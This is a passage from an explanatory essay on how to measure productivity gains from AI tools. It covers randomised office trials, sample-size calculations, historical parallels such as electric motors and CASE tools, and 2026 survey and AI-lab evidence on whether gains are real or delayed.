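The researchers then compared each engineer with herself in different weeks. She merged 15.0% more in weeks when she used an agent on three days than in weeks when she used none, and 50.1% more when she used one on five or more. These figures are weaker evidence than the 24% that the tool raises output, because an engineer on holiday uses no tool and merges little. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request and opens a useless tool every working day. In a full week she uses the tool five times and merges five pull requests, and in a week with two days' leave she uses it three times and merges three. Her output is two-thirds higher in the week when she uses the tool more, even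 though the tool has no effect.

A trial of the heart drug clofibrate shows how convincing this kind of pattern can be. The drug had little effect overall, since 20% of the men given it died within five years, against 21% of those given a dummy pill. Yet among the men given the drug, only 15% of those who took it faithfully died, against 25% of the rest. According to UC Santa Cruz, men who faithfully took the dummy pill did just as well, so men who take their pills as told evidently differ in other ways that keep them alive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues are properly cautious and call their own result an association.

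Other details of the study also matter to a buyer. The engineers already had AI help inside their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to that. The sample excluded people who had been merging very little code and those who had been merging the most. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. The study found a gain of 24.9% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI, against 11.4% in weeks when they used Anthropic's Claude Code. The authors disclose their interest and suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work.

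If hours stayed the same, 24% more pull requests would mean about 19% less time for each (1 ÷ 1.24 = 0.81). That is close to the 18% saving among METR's returning developers, but the agreement isn't confirmation, because the two studies are uncertain in different ways and pull requests are only a step toward finished work.

A bad comparison can also hide a real benefit. *Chapter 1 Controlled Experiments*, a set of notes on the statistics textbook that discusses the shunt, describes a test of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine that compared vaccinated second-graders with all first- and third-graders. Only children whose parents consented got the vaccine, and those parents were richer on average. Richer children were more likely to get polio, because fewer of them had caught it mildly as infants while their mothers' antibodies still protected them. The test therefore made the vaccine look less effective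 than it was. Similarly, if a company gives a new tool first to the teams that are furthest behind, comparing them with the other teams will make the tool look less useful than it is.

### A trial that a small team can run

Chalmers once randomised his own route to work through Boston to find the quickest on average. A small office can test a tool in much the same way by listing its tasks and flipping a coin to decide whether to do each one with or without the tool, though this takes some patience.

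Five people at an engineering firm write bids for contracts and want to know whether an AI assistant saves time. Each Monday they list the week's jobs, one line each, such as "safety section for the bridge bid", and write down how long they expect each to take by hand. As in METR's trial, they do this before a coin toss decides which jobs get the assistant, because knowing the result would affect their forecasts. Anyone who can't bear to do a job by hand puts it on a separate list. Those jobs can't be part of the trial, but if the separate list becomes as long as the main one, the team has METR's problem and should say so when it reports the result.

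*Lesson 12 Experiments* advises experimenters to "block what you can" and randomise the rest, which is easiest to do in pairs. They match two jobs of about the same kind and expected length, then toss a coin once to decide which job gets the assistant. Pairing prevents chance from giving the assistant all the short jobs. Someone who isn't doing either job should toss the coin, because people who want a particular answer easily find reasons to toss again.

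Everyone does the jobs as assigned, and each job stays in its original group whatever happens. If someone was allowed the assistant and didn't open it, the job still counts as one with the assistant, because the comparison is meant to show what happens when people have it. Moving such jobs to the other group would let people choose again, and they would choose as the surgeons did.

Workers record all the time spent on each job, including writing the request, reading the answer, redoing a bad one by hand, and the half-hour a colleague spends checking the draft. If someone leaves the assistant running and does something else, she records only the minutes she spent on the job and, separately, the time it was finished, since a manager may care about either. When a job comes back for correction within a month, they add the extra minutes to its original entry. This last rule is tedious, and people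 will forget it unless one person is responsible for asking about corrections.

A colleague who doesn't know which jobs used the assistant then checks the quality. She gets the finished drafts in a standard layout with the names removed, and marks each one as good enough to send or not. She should probably not be someone who has praised the assistant. She will sometimes guess correctly from the style which drafts used it, but a partly blind check is better than none. In a trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, neurologists who knew which patients had received one of the treatments saw a benefit from it that neurologists who didn't know did not see.

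At the end, each team member should write down how much time they think the assistant saved. The team then divides the actual time for each job by its forecast. If jobs with the assistant typically took 0.9 of their forecast and jobs by hand took 1.1, the assistant saved about 18% of the time, because 0.9 ÷ 1.1 = 0.82. The forecasts for jobs by hand were a bit low in this example, but that doesn't matter so long as the same people made the forecasts in the same way for both groups. Comparing the measured saving with their own estimates shows team members how far off they were, which will help them judge the next tool they feel strongly about.

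Some managers will object to keeping a useful tool from people half the time. *Retrolental Fibroplasia* quotes a doctor, Smithells, who noticed that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients but not to give it to all of them. A firm that buys a tool for everyone without testing it is also experimenting, but will learn much less.

The trial will measure the saving on the jobs people list. It won't include jobs they would take on only because the assistant has made them easier, so of the three uplifts, its result will be closest to the one on old tasks. It also can't show what happens if everybody uses the assistant all the time and the person who checks the bids can't keep up.

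### How many jobs it takes

Jobs vary so much in length that a modest time saving is easy to miss. Statisticians usually deal with this by using the logarithm of the time, so that a job that takes twice as long as usual is as far from the middle as one that takes half as long. If the natural logarithm of job time has a standard deviation of 0.9 and the typical job takes an hour, about two-thirds of jobs will take between 24 minutes and two and a half hours.

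The number of jobs needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation and d is the logarithm of the ratio between the two times. The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference where there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A 20% saving means that jobs take 0.8 times as long, and the natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223. So

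n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.81 ÷ 0.0498 ≈ 255.

The team needs about 255 jobs with the assistant and 255 without. If the five of them list four jobs each per week, that takes about six months, and by then the assistant will have changed.

Forecasts help because they account in advance for some of the variation in how long jobs take. If they cut the remaining standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.6, the number of jobs needed falls to about 113 per group, or 11 weeks. That requires a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of forecast and actual time, better than the 0.6 or so that METR's developers achieved in plain hours. The target still seems reasonable, because the width of METR's 2025 interval implies a remaining standard deviation of about 0.6.

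| True saving in time | Jobs per group with no forecasts (0.9) | Jobs per group with good forecasts (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 | 509 |
| 20% | 255 | 113 |
| 30% | 100 | 44 |
| 50% | 26 | 12 |

An enthusiast who says that the assistant makes her twice as fast is claiming a 50% saving in time. The bottom row of the table shows that a team with good forecasts can test that claim with a couple of dozen jobs, which is little more than a week's work. The team should do a few more jobs than the table gives, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed for very small groups. It should also include other people's jobs if it wants to know how much time the assistant saves them.

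The top row shows how hard it is to detect a small saving. If the team stops after 20 jobs in each group and finds a saving of 20%, the interval runs from about 45% less time to 16% more, even with good forecasts. The team can't tell from this whether the assistant saves time, but it can fairly say that the assistant is unlikely to be halving the time. That may be all it needs to know if the price makes sense only at that speed.

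The formula also treats every job as independent, but jobs done by the same person are related. If one of the five people gets twice as fast with the assistant and the other four don't change, the average will look like a modest gain for everybody. With so few people, it's worth comparing each person's results before quoting an average, but those results don't support firm conclusions about any one person.

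In 1978, Chalmers and his colleagues showed that many trials in leading medical journals were too small to detect or rule out effects that would matter to patients. According to Dickersin and Chalmers, he later regretted the paper's influence because some doctors used it as an excuse not to run trials. His better answer was to combine the results of small trials of the same question. Five teams in a company that each do 20 jobs with the assistant and 20 without will together have 100 in each group, enough to detect a time saving of a little over 20% if their forecasts are good. They have to agree beforehand to record time the same way and to report their results whatever they find.

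## How long to wait for gains in firms and the economy

Suppose the firm's five teams find in their trial that the assistant saves a fifth of the time on each job. The firm's accounts may still look the same a year later. The saving may be too small to stand out from the usual ups and downs in contracts, the firm may need another year to turn spare hours into extra bids, or the spare hours may never lead to more work. Supporters of a disappointing technology nearly always say that its gains are late. Sometimes they have been right, even when the delay lasted decades, so a manager needs some way to tell whether gains are late or not coming at all.

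### Computers and the productivity statistics

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The Solow paradox is named after this remark. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, American output per hour of work grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the earlier rate and about 58 years at the later one.

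Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, noted that the computing power delivered to the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. He sorted possible explanations for the paradox into four groups, which LibreTexts' *The Paradox* reproduces. The table adds invented examples and shows whether waiting would help.

| Explanation | Example | Would a gain appear later? |
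|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Bank customers can get cash at midnight, and no statistic counts this as extra output | The gain already exists, but the figures may never show it |
| Lags | Staff need two years to learn a system and change how they work | Yes, if they do change |
| Redistribution | A better sales database wins customers from a rival | In one firm's accounts, but not in the national total |
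| Mismanagement | Managers buy computers to look modern | No, unless the managers change |

Brynjolfsson thought it was too early to choose an explanation. In 1998 he and Lorin Hitt reported that computers raised productivity in individual firms, but by widely varying amounts. In a 2003 paper on 527 large American firms, they found that the measured contribution of computers was up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year. This supports the view that the gains take time to appear, although well-run firms may both buy more computers and grow faster for other reasons.

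*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the usual explanations, starting with the small share of the economy's equipment that computers made up. If computers are 2% of all the buildings and machines that firms own, even an excellent return on them hardly raises national productivity. Solow could see computers everywhere because they sat in plain view on desks.

US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade. In 2000 Solow told The New York Times that computers now showed up in the statistics. But a 2001 McKinsey Global Institute study found that six industries, including retail and wholesale trade, accounted for nearly all of the acceleration. Hotels and retail banks had also spent heavily on information technology, but their productivity growth had not sped up. A hotel chain told in 1990 to wait for gains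 would therefore still have been waiting after national productivity growth accelerated.

### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for patience in 1990, by analogy to electricity. Econlib (2007) repeats an account of his argument that starts with Werner von Siemens's 1866 invention of the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s.

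In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The shaft wasted a lot of power through friction, and it had to turn even if only one machine was working. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and placed machines according to how much power each needed. When electric motors became available, many owners saved some fuel by replacing the steam engine with one big motor, but they kept the shafts and belts.

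The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, on one floor, under a lighter roof with space for overhead cranes. If one machine broke, the others kept running. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899 and about half two decades later. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of these smaller motors.

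Owners who waited to electrify could have good reason, since an old factory that still made money was worth keeping until it wore out, and electricity was expensive at first. The delay came largely from the cost of rebuilding factories, which better motors could not remove.

Triplett doubted that electricity was a good guide to computers, because the price of computing had fallen much faster than the price of electricity ever did. The analogy also benefits from hindsight, since an advocate of PointCast, which later failed, could have used it in 1998. It shows only that a long delay doesn't prove failure. It also gives a reason to check whether firms have changed how they work. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant but keeps every approval and weekly meeting is probably doing something like what early factories did when they installed one big electric motor to drive the old shaft.

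### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that optimism about a technology's future and disappointment with its record so far can both be reasonable. They expect the gap between the two to be widest while an economy is restructuring around the technology. Their 2021 paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*, explains why measured productivity falls and then rises, in the shape of a J. While a firm reorganises, it pays people to build things that aren't counted as output in its accounts, such as new procedures and trained staff, so its measured productivity falls. Later the firm uses those procedures to produce more, and because they were never counted as an investment, productivity seems to rise by more than it really has.

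A hypothetical insurer has 100 claims handlers, who each settle 1,000 claims a year. It buys an AI system and takes ten handlers off claims for two years, then five for a third year, to rewrite procedures, clean up records and train the others.

| Year | Handlers settling claims | Handlers reorganising | Claims per handler still settling them | Claims settled | Adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
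| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1,050 | 94,500 | 102,500 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 1,120 | 106,400 | 107,400 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 115,000 |

The last column treats the reorganisation as an investment. It adds the claims that the reorganisers would have settled in the old way, and from the following year it subtracts a fifth of everything spent on reorganising so far, to cover wear and the money tied up. For year 2 that gives

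94,500 + 10,000 − 2,000 = 102,500.

The staff stays at 100, so productivity moves in step with the number of claims settled. Measured productivity is down 10% in year 1, although nothing has really got worse, and up 20% in year 4, when the real gain is 15%. The insurer settles 15,500 fewer claims over the first two years than it otherwise would have, and doesn't make them up until the middle of year 4. If it cancels the project at the end of year 2, it takes the full loss and gets none of the later gains.

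If the system were useless, the insurer would still settle 90,000 claims in year 1, so counting claims that year could not distinguish a useless system from a good one. In year 2 the difference would be only 4,500 claims, which a mild winter might also cause. The fourth numerical column of the table, claims per handler still settling them, gives clearer evidence. A firm can calculate that figure only if it records the hours spent on reorganising separately from those spent on ordinary work. Few firms do, although it costs almost nothing.

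Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated how much investment of this kind American statistics had missed. After adjusting for the investment that went with computers and software, they estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. They inferred the size of the hidden investment partly from stock prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm whose computers come with good procedures. But investors can also pay more because they're excited. To the extent that share prices contained hype, the method counts it as useful capital, which would be a serious problem if anyone applied the method to AI companies today.

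Even a proven system can take a long time to change how people work. In *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, Loran (2026) describes an airline she worked with at Google. It built software to balance crews, aircraft and passengers when flights ran late. The software's value was clear, she writes, but the controllers took 18 months to go from accepting half of its recommendations to accepting nearly all. They were responsible for passengers' lives, so some caution was surely right. Plans to extend the system across the network then stalled. Loran doesn't name the airline, so outsiders can't check how much it gained.

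### Software tools that firms bought and didn't use

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) is an awkward example for anyone who recommends patience. In the 1980s and early 1990s, CASE tools let developers draw diagrams of a planned system, checked the diagrams for contradictions, and sometimes generated code from them. Vendors promised big improvements in productivity, and many companies bought the tools. In 1992, software researcher Chris Kemerer reported estimates that a year after introduction, 70% of the tools were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity.

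In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999), Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer explained how a technology can look successful when many firms have acquired it but few have deployed it. For each technology, they drew one curve for the share of firms that had acquired it so far and another for the share that had deployed it, and called the space between them the assimilation gap. Among the three software technologies they studied, the gap was very large for CASE tools and moderate for relational databases and a family of simplified programming languages. Some delay between buying and using is therefore normal, even for databases, which became standard almost everywhere.

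Suppose that after five years, 60 firms in 100 have bought each of two products. For product A, 50 of the 60 use it regularly, and for product B, 12 do. The sales charts are identical, so a forecaster who looks only at sales will expect both products to become universal. Fichman and Kemerer thought that a large gap between buying and using was likely when a technology is hard to learn and when its value depends on how many others use it. Firms then buy early because they expect everyone else to buy, and find out afterwards how hard it is to learn.

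Kemerer made a version of the J-curve argument about CASE. He pointed out that the first project with a new tool is often slower than one done the old way, so managers who judged the tool by that project would drop it too soon. Some firms probably did. But a tool that never brings gains causes the same dip, as in the insurer's first year.

### Signs of delay and signs of failure

Four signs would have helped someone to tell electric motors from CASE tools before the outcome was known.

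| Sign | Electric motors, around 1910 | CASE tools, around 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| People keep using it when nobody makes them | Factories with some motors installed more | Most of the tools fell out of use |
| The best-organised users gain more each year | New plants designed around motors ran better than converted ones | Some groups reported gains, which did not spread |
| The tool gets better or cheaper | Electricity became cheaper and motors smaller | Many tools suited mainframe computers, and developers were moving to PCs |
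| Somebody can name the obstacle and is removing it | Firms replaced old buildings as they wore out | Learning took months, and few managers allowed for it |

Rising gains among the best-organised users are the most informative sign of whether to keep waiting, because a useless tool can't produce them for long. Continued use is weaker evidence when an employer counts it, as the medical-device company with its quota of 200 queries found. An obstacle is also a weak reason to expect gains later if nobody has a plan to remove it. A firm could excuse a missing gain for any number of years by saying that "people need to change their mindset."

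The table also relies on hindsight. In 1910, electric motors supplied perhaps a quarter of the power that drove factory machinery and had no clear effect on national productivity, so an observer might reasonably have been unsure whether gains would follow. The signs can make later gains seem more or less likely, but they can't show for certain whether gains will come.

### What firms and countries have gained from AI by late 2026

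The largest survey of company leaders found a gain from AI close to zero. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with the central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany and an Australian university to question senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 89% of executives saw no boost from AI to sales per employee over the previous three years, which is the source of the headline figure of about 90%.

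| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Executives reporting no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Average effect on employment | About zero | −0.7% |

The executives chose one of five answers, ranging from a large fall to a large rise, and Yotzov and colleagues converted these to percentages, counting a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. If the 11% who saw some effect had all chosen "small rise", the average would be 0.275%, so the 0.29% depends almost entirely on the value assigned to that one answer. An executive is also unlikely to notice a half-percent rise in sales per employee and would reasonably report no effect, so the survey is much better evidence against large gains than against small ones.

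The sample is otherwise strong, since staff at the central banks checked who the respondents were and the executives' past forecasts of their own sales a year ahead had been accurate. But that record is weak evidence for their forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain from AI over three years, because nobody had comparable experience to forecast from. The executives expected output to rise by only about 0.8%, so roughly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

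The survey also shows something like an assimilation gap. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of them didn't use it at all. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the companies that use its products most, which it calls frontier firms, with typical customers. At frontier firms, 21% of weekly users had tried plugins, which connect the AI to a company's own data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% among OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI sells these features, so it has a reason to suggest that customers are missing out. Still, the figures suggest that typical firms have bought more than they have deployed.

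The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, the strictest test of effects on pay, found that chatbots saved workers about 2.8% of their hours. Two years after chatbots arrived, the researchers could largely rule out effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours, according to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*. But this is weak evidence about output, because employers don't automatically pay people more for saving time. If a tenth of a 2.8% saving reached a worker's pay, her earnings would rise by 0.28%, far too little for the study to detect. Workers' tasks did change. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 750 corporate executives, also found a shift from routine clerical roles towards skilled technical ones, with little sign of an overall loss of jobs so far.

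Profits haven't moved much either. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that hadn't changed. Loran compares that figure with a survey in which 80% of employees said AI made them more productive, and concludes that in nearly two-thirds of organisations none of the value has reached the accounts. But profit is a poor measure of output. If every firm in an industry saves the same amount and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers gain and profits don't change.

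Firms that prepared for AI do seem to gain more. The Decoder describes a European study by Aldasoro and colleagues in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, without reducing employment in the short term. The effect was larger in medium and large firms, and in firms that had also invested in software, data and training. Both the J-curve and David's work on factories would lead one to expect this. Fortune reports a finding by Mark Ma that firms whose employees write more warmly about AI in online reviews tend to be more productive. Ma argues that layoffs attributed to AI hurt morale and cancel the gain. He may be right, but the link may also exist because employees of successful companies are probably happier in general.

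American productivity has grown faster since 2021, and the Decoder reports that the figures for 2025 looked stronger still. Few economists credit AI. Fortune mentions remote work and job cuts at overstaffed technology firms as likelier causes, and the Budget Lab at Yale advises against reading the data as an AI boom. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

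A real gain could easily go unnoticed in productivity statistics. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that people who use generative AI save 5.4% of their work hours, or 1.4% of hours across the whole workforce, and that this could raise productivity by about 1.1%. If that gain arrived evenly over three years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year, while American productivity growth often changes by more than one point from one year to the next.

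### Measured gains inside AI companies

Companies that build AI are a very different case. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, in an assessment that took 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and included interviews with about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests of ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

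Anthropic's supply of computing power was growing too, but METR was confident this didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR says much of what Anthropic redacted was open to more than one interpretation.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how that could be compatible with a doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

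Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose that computing power used to contribute *a* to each year's improvement and better methods *b*. If the total doubles while the contribution of computing power stays the same, methods must now contribute

2(*a* + *b*) − *a* = *a* + 2*b*,

which is 2 + *a*/*b* times as much as before. If *a* was between half of *b* and equal to it, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

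Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress on methods is the square root of their product. With the same number of experiments, researchers must do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²) to find methods two to three times as fast. She raises this to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new one takes more effort. That is close to the factor of 12 that staff report.

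The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because it depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were 0.7 instead of one half, the same doubling would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much work, and the staff would be overestimating a good deal. Kwa's July estimate from merged code was about 2.5, though it covered an earlier period and only the help that AI gave with coding. Subtracting 2 from 12 doesn't give the gap between reported and measured gains, since the 12 counts labour and the 2 counts improvement in models. Even if everyone at Anthropic is right about their own work, a tenfold change for each researcher becomes a doubling for the company.

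OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its research staff worked, up from less than one before June. Each researcher was also running more experiments, although the company had more computing power available. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures, because the steps hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

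In November, OpenAI's second post with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate differed greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of the time when writing the complex code that runs finished models for users.

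Part of the rise from 23% to 46% may be a selection effect, since researchers learn which tasks to hand over to agents. The agents are also expensive. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 a day in October. The October rate comes to about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own product, but an ordinary firm that worked this way would have to weigh the extra output against a bill larger than most salaries.

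### How both pictures can be true

The executives and the AI companies were describing different periods. The executives' answers covered the three years up to the winter of 2025–26, while the acceleration that METR measured began in October 2025. The two groups were also describing different amounts of use, since using AI for an hour and a half a week can't double anyone's output.

Large gains in a few firms may have little effect on the national average. If firms that produce 2% of a country's output became 50% more productive and the rest didn't change, national output would rise by 1%. Bottlenecks such as review also keep gains small within ordinary firms.

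Small improvements in a tool can also make a sudden difference. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and writing instructions for an agent and checking its result takes 35 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The average saving in minutes is the success rate multiplied by 180, minus 35.

| Success rate | Average saving on a three-hour task |
|---|---|
| 19% | about 0 |
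| 23% | 6 minutes |
| 46% | 48 minutes |
| 79% | 107 minutes |

With these invented costs, OpenAI's agents would have saved almost none of the time in March and more than a quarter of it in October. A firm that tested the tool in March and rejected it would have been right at the time. Costs vary between firms, and if checking takes an hour and a half, as it might for a legal contract, a firm would lose time with a success rate of 46%.

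Ordinary firms may not see the same gains as AI companies, which are close to ideal users of AI. Staff at AI companies build the tools and get them early, and a computer can score the results of many of their tasks. A hospital or a building firm has few tasks like that. The measured gains at Anthropic are good evidence that large gains are possible, but we can't infer much from them about how much of the economy will see such gains, or when.

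By the four signs, AI in late 2026 looks more like electric motors than like CASE tools. Use is growing, the better-prepared firms gain more, and the tools are improving quickly. The remaining sign, an obstacle that somebody is removing, varies from firm to firm. The Decoder estimates that a new technology typically takes a decade to have a measurable effect on productivity, judging by the PC, the internet and cloud computing. This is a rough rule, since all three of those technologies succeeded.

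### When to measure again

A trial result goes out of date when the tool changes. METR's two trials, less than a year apart, gave estimates of opposite sign for the developers who took part in both. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Constant testing would still be wasteful, because a small test can't detect a small change.

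A sensible interval between tests is the smallest change the test can detect divided by the rate of change. At OpenAI the success rate rose 23 percentage points in seven months, about 3.3 points a month. For two tests of *n* tasks each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their success rates is at most about 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*).

| Tasks in each test | Margin of error on the change | Interval at 3.3 points a month |
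|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 6 months |
| 100 | 14 points | 4 months |
| 200 | 10 points | 3 months |

For most offices this means testing twice a year, which is also how often Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey. Testing sooner makes sense if the supplier releases a much better model or the price changes a lot. Each test should reuse some tasks from the last one, so that a rise in the success rate on those tasks can't come from people choosing easier work. The team should replace a few of the tasks each time as its real work changes.

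A firm that has started to reorganise needs a date for stopping as well as dates for testing, and it should choose the stopping date before the dip begins. The insurer could decide in year 0 to stop at the end of year 2 unless the handlers still settling claims settle at least 3% more of them than before. People rarely set such a limit once they have started spending, because another release is usually due soon.

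A firm that has only bought a few subscriptions can wait cheaply, testing the tools every six months for years. Reorganising is expensive, and some of that spending is wasted whenever the tools change. Staff who spent 2024 learning how to phrase requests for one chatbot, for example, got little lasting use from it. Clean records, shorter chains of approval and a list of how long the firm's jobs normally take will still be useful if the firm changes tools or stops using them. A firm that isn't sure whether its gains are delayed or not coming can start with those.
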